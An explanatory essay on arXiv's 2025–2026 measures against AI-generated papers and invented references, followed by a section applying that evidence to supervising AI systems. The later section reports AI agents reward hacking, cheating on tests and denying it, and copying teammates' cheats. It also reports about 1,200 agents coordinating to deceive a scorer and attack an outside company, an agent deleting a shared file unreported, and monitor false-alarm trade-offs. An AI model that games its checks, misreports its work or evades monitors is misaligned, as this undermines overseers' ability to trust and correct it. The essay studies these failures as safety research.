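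On 31 October 2025 arXiv stopped considering computer-science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (announced in *Attention Authors*, 2025). According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv had never formally welcomed either kind of paper, but its moderators used to accept some of particular academic interest.

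The rule targets papers that a language model can write without doing any research. It shifts the job of judging whether a survey has any insight from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences, some of which, including NeurIPS, are also struggling with AI-written position papers. The rule also delays good papers, which matters most when a paper gives an opinion on a current dispute.

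Stanford's computer scientists can instead post their review and position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a permanent identifier immediately. Researchers without a university have to find another server.

### Sponsors for newcomers

Until January 2026, a first-time author could usually post on arXiv with just an email address from a university or research institute. Since 21 January, they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, according to the science journalist Jones (2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones that the change was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the relevant section of arXiv don't need an endorsement, and neither do some co-authors of earlier papers. In mathematics, an author can qualify automatically by having an institutional email address and claiming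 a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

Endorsement also makes it harder to return after a ban. Account bans failed at curl because people could open new accounts, but a banned arXiv author who opened one would need an established researcher to vouch for it.

### One strike for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include references to works that do not exist and remarks a chatbot left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace made-up data with real results. Dietterich argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

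Authors may still use language models to draft, edit or analyse. A section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that if someone in a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without permission, arXiv would let the collaboration deal with that person first rather than suspend everyone.

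Dietterich said that after the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder version, in which banned authors can ask for reinstatement after a year and arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers only in some cases. It typically lifts that restriction after three such papers.

### Why an invented reference is good evidence

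arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report ones it missed. But the software only suggests where to look. The case for a ban depends on something in the paper that a moderator can show to the author, and neither of them has to trust a detector's score. An unusual writing style cannot make a real article disappear from the library. It also makes no difference whether a model or a person invented the reference, since the author should have noticed either way.

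Finding such references automatically is hard. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases of academic work. Their software matched 95.1% at the first attempt. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references and to correct titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Many of these were real works that the databases did not list.

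The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' data had about 30 references each. If 1.54% of references were unmatched and spread evenly, about 37% of papers would have at least one. A server that automatically banned authors for an unmatched reference would punish many honest people. Zhao and colleagues removed more false alarms by searching Google Scholar for the unmatched references, but a moderator who wants incontrovertible evidence still has to check each remaining one by hand.

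Google Scholar may also become a less reliable check. It creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works themselves, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for invented works. Their software accepted a reference if several papers had cited the same title, so software of this kind will accept an invented reference if enough authors copy it from one another.

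A paper can also have accurate references but no substance. engrXiv, a preprint server for engineering, complained in its *Wrap of 2025* (2025) of submissions that sounded technical and were coherent enough to pass a casual glance. arXiv's ban will miss these, as well as papers that cite real articles for claims the articles don't make. Once authors know the rule, careful ones will check their references before submitting, which improves the reference lists but makes a clean list weaker evidence that the author did any other work.

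### How common invented references are

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the most widely quoted count in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 biomedical papers that appeared in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method:

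1. Software took each reference that carried a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to a particular article, and looked up the article with that number.
2. It compared the article's details with those in the reference and flagged mismatches.
3. Filters removed flags that were probably false alarms, such as those caused by abbreviated titles.
4. The software searched four databases for each remaining reference. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of them listed the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another number.

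It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026.

The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the three years, they would make up roughly a third of the few references flagged in 2023 but a much smaller share of those flagged in 2026, so correcting for them would make the increase steeper.

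The count probably misses most invented references. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated precision but not recall. They also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the study would include an invented reference only if it carried another article's identifier.

Zhao and colleagues did not require an identifier, and their estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times as high. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT and attributed the excess to language models. By that method, invented references made up 0.27% of the total in PubMed Central by August 2025, compared with about 0.013% in Topaz and colleagues' data at the end of that year. Part of the gap could come from other changes since 2022 that made real references harder to match.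 The method also gives only a total, so arXiv could not use it to identify which authors to ban.

Neither study proves that language models caused the increase. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, as another possible cause. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use. Changes in databases alone would not easily explain that pattern.

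### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, also had access to 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators therefore tended to reject papers with more invented references, even though they did not routinely check references. But an estimated 78.8% of invented references were in papers they accepted.

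Journals removed few of the invented references already in preprints. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The top tenth of journals by scientific impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear trend in between. These results weaken the case for arXiv requiring peer review before posting, at least as a check on references.

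Peer reviewers judge the argument and seldom look up every source. The fake references that Topaz and colleagues found were also convincing, with correct formatting, plausible dates and the names of real researchers in the field. In one 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated.

Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers run automated reference checks before peer review. Journals would still have to deal with ordinary mistakes, since about one in four references in medical journals contains some error. An editor could ask the author for a copy of any work the software cannot find. An honest author can usually supply one in minutes, and the editor does not have to accuse anyone of using AI.

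### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could apply it widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he said that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, even if they pursued only a small fraction of offenders. If arXiv punished only a few, he added, authors would have little reason to change.

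Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 invented references. If each affected paper had three, about 1,100 papers would need review that month. At half an hour each, that would take about 560 hours, the work of three or four full-time employees, before any appeals.

Partial enforcement may still deter people who post often, because one offence is enough for a ban and each careless paper adds to the risk of being caught. If each careless paper has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, someone who posts ten a year has about a 40% chance of losing access, compared with 5% for someone who posts one. And if that person bought the paper from a paper mill to get a degree or a job, a year without arXiv may not matter to them.

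Anna Abalkina, who investigates paper mills at the Free University of Berlin, defended the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, not legitimate authors. The evidence on invented references only partly supports her. In Topaz and colleagues' study, 91% of the affected papers had one or two invented references, and Zhao and colleagues found that the increase on arXiv came mostly from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references were unmatched. Many who break the rule are therefore probably researchers who trusted a chatbot's suggestions in an otherwise genuine paper. A year's ban is a severe penalty for one unchecked reference, although it may be the most effective way to make these researchers check.

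The rules have not visibly reduced the flow of papers. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, after the limit on review articles and the endorsement rule had taken effect. There might have been more without the rules. In July Sigurðsson said that the rejection rate had risen and the number of papers held for closer inspection had risen faster. He also said that new screening tools take a lot of work to test and install but soon go out of date, because AI models change and authors react to arXiv's measures.

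A better test of the ban would be whether authors have become more careful. arXiv could repeat Zhao and colleagues' analysis on papers submitted before and after May 2026, including rejected ones. If the share of invented references fell on arXiv but not on servers without such a penalty, the ban would be a likely reason.

### The cost to outsiders

The endorsement rule excludes people according to whom they know. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but someone working alone may have to write to strangers, who have little reason to vouch for them. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the system puts such people at a structural disadvantage. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

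arXiv can point out that newcomers are more likely to submit papers with invented references. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' estimates for four collections. They compared the last authors of papers with invented references with those of similar papers, counting publications up to 2022.

| Collection | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Authors' earlier publications, compared with similar papers | Authors with no earlier publications |
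|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 62% fewer | 32% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 63% fewer | 9% |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 73% fewer | 51% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 27% fewer | 4% |

Even so, about two-thirds of the arXiv authors in this group had published before 2023. Many of them could presumably post without an endorsement, so the rule would not have stopped them. A higher rate among newcomers also does not mean that most newcomers are careless.

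People who cannot find a sponsor can use other servers, but those are becoming stricter too. engrXiv declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 and planned to recruit more volunteer moderators. *Open Letter* proposes that arXiv let unsponsored authors submit provisionally and have its own staff review their papers. arXiv would then judge newcomers by their work instead of their contacts, but its moderators would have more papers to read.

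## How far the platform evidence applies to supervising AI systems

Companies that build language models score machine-made output during training to adjust the model, and after release to help decide whether an agent's work goes ahead.

### Where developers use automated raters

Part of a language model's training depends on a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. To build one, a developer has people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains a model to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can also have a general-purpose language model grade answers against written criteria.

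Some tasks need no such judgement. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, ordinary software can check the result. Even then, a model may score well in an unintended way, which researchers call reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

When a model works as an agent, monitoring software can read a record of the model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. The software can stop an action or flag it for a person to review.

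| | Platform | Model in training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater scores | Posts, papers, apps, accounts | Answers to training tasks | Actions and finished work |
| Effect of a high score | Reach, money or acceptance | Similar answers become more likely | The work goes ahead |
| What people check | Appeals and some flagged items | Pairs of answers and samples | Flagged actions and samples |

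In all three cases, a small amount of human judgement has to guide software that scores a very large amount of output. The outputs that score well succeed, including those the software overrated.

### How quality rises and then falls

The 2022 OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as they score higher with an imperfect rater. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller reward model scored highest.

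As n grew, true quality first rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's scores kept rising. The results fitted a simple formula:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary output. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the rater's flaws reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

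Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of 10 answers improves true quality by 0.83, and keeping the best of 150 improves it by 1.00, the maximum for this rater. The improvement falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training the model on the scores, instead of selecting among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall in true quality.

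Random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall, because they would shrink the gains without reversing them. Either the rater made some extreme errors, or the selected answers scored well because of systematic flaws in its ratings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

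Recent theory links the problem to the supply of human judgement. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, true quality can improve roughly in proportion to the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization gains nothing and may make the answers worse. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

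Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly as more human judgements are collected. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 41%, and doubling the original limit would take a trillion. For best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1, so the number of attempts worth making grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer already making that many attempts would gain nothing from making 100 times as many without more comparisons.

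Both experiments used a model instead of people to judge quality, so any flaw it shared with the smaller raters counted as a strength. By human standards, the decline might have started sooner.

### Models that prefer their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested whether models can do its staff's work, with people grading the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference could reject an employee's draft in favor of its own worse one.

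This could happen without favouritism, because a model that cannot tell what makes a chart clear will draw a cluttered one and then fail to recognise that an employee's is better. Either way, the developer has a rater that approves the faults the model tends to produce. However, Epoch's staff decided which work was better, and they may favour their own house style.

Using a more capable model as the rater may not correct its bias towards its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which the more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

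### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from Faisal and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

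| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences of a few points mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also probably offer more opportunities to cheat than everyday work does. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

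Base rates matter here as they do for spam. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a day at these cheating rates, and its monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 99.4% of the monitor's flags would be correct, but the monitor would miss 628 cases of cheating each day. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor would miss only eight, but more than half of its flags would be false. When a model cheats less often, each flag is less likely to be correct, and staff who keep finding false alarms may stop checking flags closely.

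Agents also cheat on tasks whose answers software can check. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The automatic check could confirm that an answer was right but not that the agent had worked it out.

Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST identified four cases on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. Three of the cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5 and one involved its o3 model. Kouremetis puts the rate in NIST's audit at 0.3% of the logs. Newer models may cheat more, or the later audit may have caught more of the cheating.

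Asking AI agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The curl project had a similar experience when it asked people whether they had used AI to write their security reports.

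Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people report only what they notice. The collection does not count the tasks that went well, so it cannot show how often agents cheat.

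### Where a spammer is the easier opponent

The comparison with spam may make AI oversight look easier than it is. Spammers usually get little information from a platform. A bookseller might tell them it removed a title, but not how close the title came to passing. But a model in training can receive a score for every attempt, and the training software uses the scores to change the model.

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the rater. A spammer who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A training run with ten million attempts would find it about 100 times even if the model never changed, and each high score makes similar attempts more likely.

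The rater and the model may also share blind spots. A developer may build both from the same data or the same earlier model, so that the rater overlooks the errors the model makes. Adding another rater from the same family would then help little, just as a second AI-text detector adds little if it misses the same texts as the first.

Agents that work together can copy one another's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

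The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most platforms hide the spam they remove, but a shared work log can leave a rejected cheat visible. Vaid's results suggest that developers should remove cheats from the log instead of just marking them as failures.

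In a real case in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer, according to Faisal. They also attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test. A monitor that checked each agent's work separately could miss such coordination. An approach like the cluster removal that Google's researchers developed for video channels could help by examining links between agents as well as what each one produces.

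Human supervisors of AI systems may be less independent than a platform's moderators, who seldom deal with the person whose post they are judging. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In the trial, 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own views cannot explain such close agreement. A developer that relies on experts to catch an agent's mistakes would do better to have some of them judge the work before they see the agent's advice.

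### What developers can do that platforms cannot

In other ways the comparison makes AI oversight look harder than it is. Platforms struggle to find out who made an item and whether a banned spammer has returned under another name. A developer knows which model produced each output and can keep a full record of how it was produced. If the model cheats, the developer can retrain or withdraw it, and the model cannot return under a new account.

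Developers can also run experiments on the system they are supervising. In Kouremetis's study, every model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, and people could audit all 1,518 records. A bookseller can't make a spammer repeat the same submission under different rules to see which work. Developers can also turn a failure into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face attack, that the company designed for its next model. Such a test can show whether a new model repeats a known failure, but not whether it will fail in a new way.

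Unlike professional spammers, AI models don't depend on spam for income, and they may stop cheating if told to. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating in Kouremetis's study from 33.0% to 8.5%. A notice on an upload page seems unlikely to have that effect on professional spammers. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Training can also reward cheating unintentionally. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

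The developer's greatest advantage may be control over how hard a model optimises for the rater. A platform cannot make spammers stop after 150 attempts, but a developer can end training at any point. In the 2022 OpenAI study, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the rater's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. A developer can find the point where quality peaks only by measuring it another way, such as by having people judge fresh samples throughout training.

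A developer can also inspect a model's internal computations, whereas a platform can examine only a spammer's behaviour. But a business that rents an agent may be unable to inspect or retrain the model. Its position is closer to a platform's, because it has to judge work from a system that someone else built.

### Work that software can check

The case for automated oversight is strongest for tasks with checkable answers, because a developer can measure success directly and use AI to improve the model without asking a person to judge every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to train a target model, and tested the results on safety benchmarks while trying to preserve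 the model's other abilities.

The best methods greatly reduced the misbehaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These extra tests matter because nobody had optimised for them, which is also why Apple's trial of its search ranking with real users matters. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

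Gray Swan's results are also somewhat encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, down from 14.1% for Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. These comparisons do not show what caused the improvement, and Flash may not be a direct predecessor of every Gemini 4 model. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models must cheat more.

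Raters can improve along with the models they grade. In the 2022 study, larger reward models and more comparisons produced better answers, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model five times as large did not exploit the reward model's flaws more, since the true quality of its answers peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller model's. This is encouraging, but the study compared only two sizes of language model, both far weaker than today's. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models can be more biased towards their own work.

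### Work that still needs a person's judgement

Sceptics reply that success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of success on other tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

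OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that the same model met 65% of the criteria for human employees on Epoch's office work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer had to ask whether the experiment made sense, because checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

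The gap may be closing. In October Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 65%, but in November its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. However, the scores come from few tasks, so a change in one or two can move the average noticeably. The October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

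Better work from the models would not by itself solve the supervision problem, because someone still has to recognise which work is good. Epoch's scores are informative because people did the grading. If a model that preferred its own work had graded it, the model could have reported success long before the employees agreed. Participants in the AAAI-26 pilot complained most often that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly, and no automatic check of a research paper covers those qualities.

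Chen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They chose measurable failures partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to check whether a fix worked. They distinguish these failures from tasks on which flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass. The disagreement between optimists and sceptics is therefore largely about how much of a model's work developers can break down into checkable parts. Tests can show that a program returns the right results, but they may not show that its design will be easy to maintain or that it solves the customer's actual problem.
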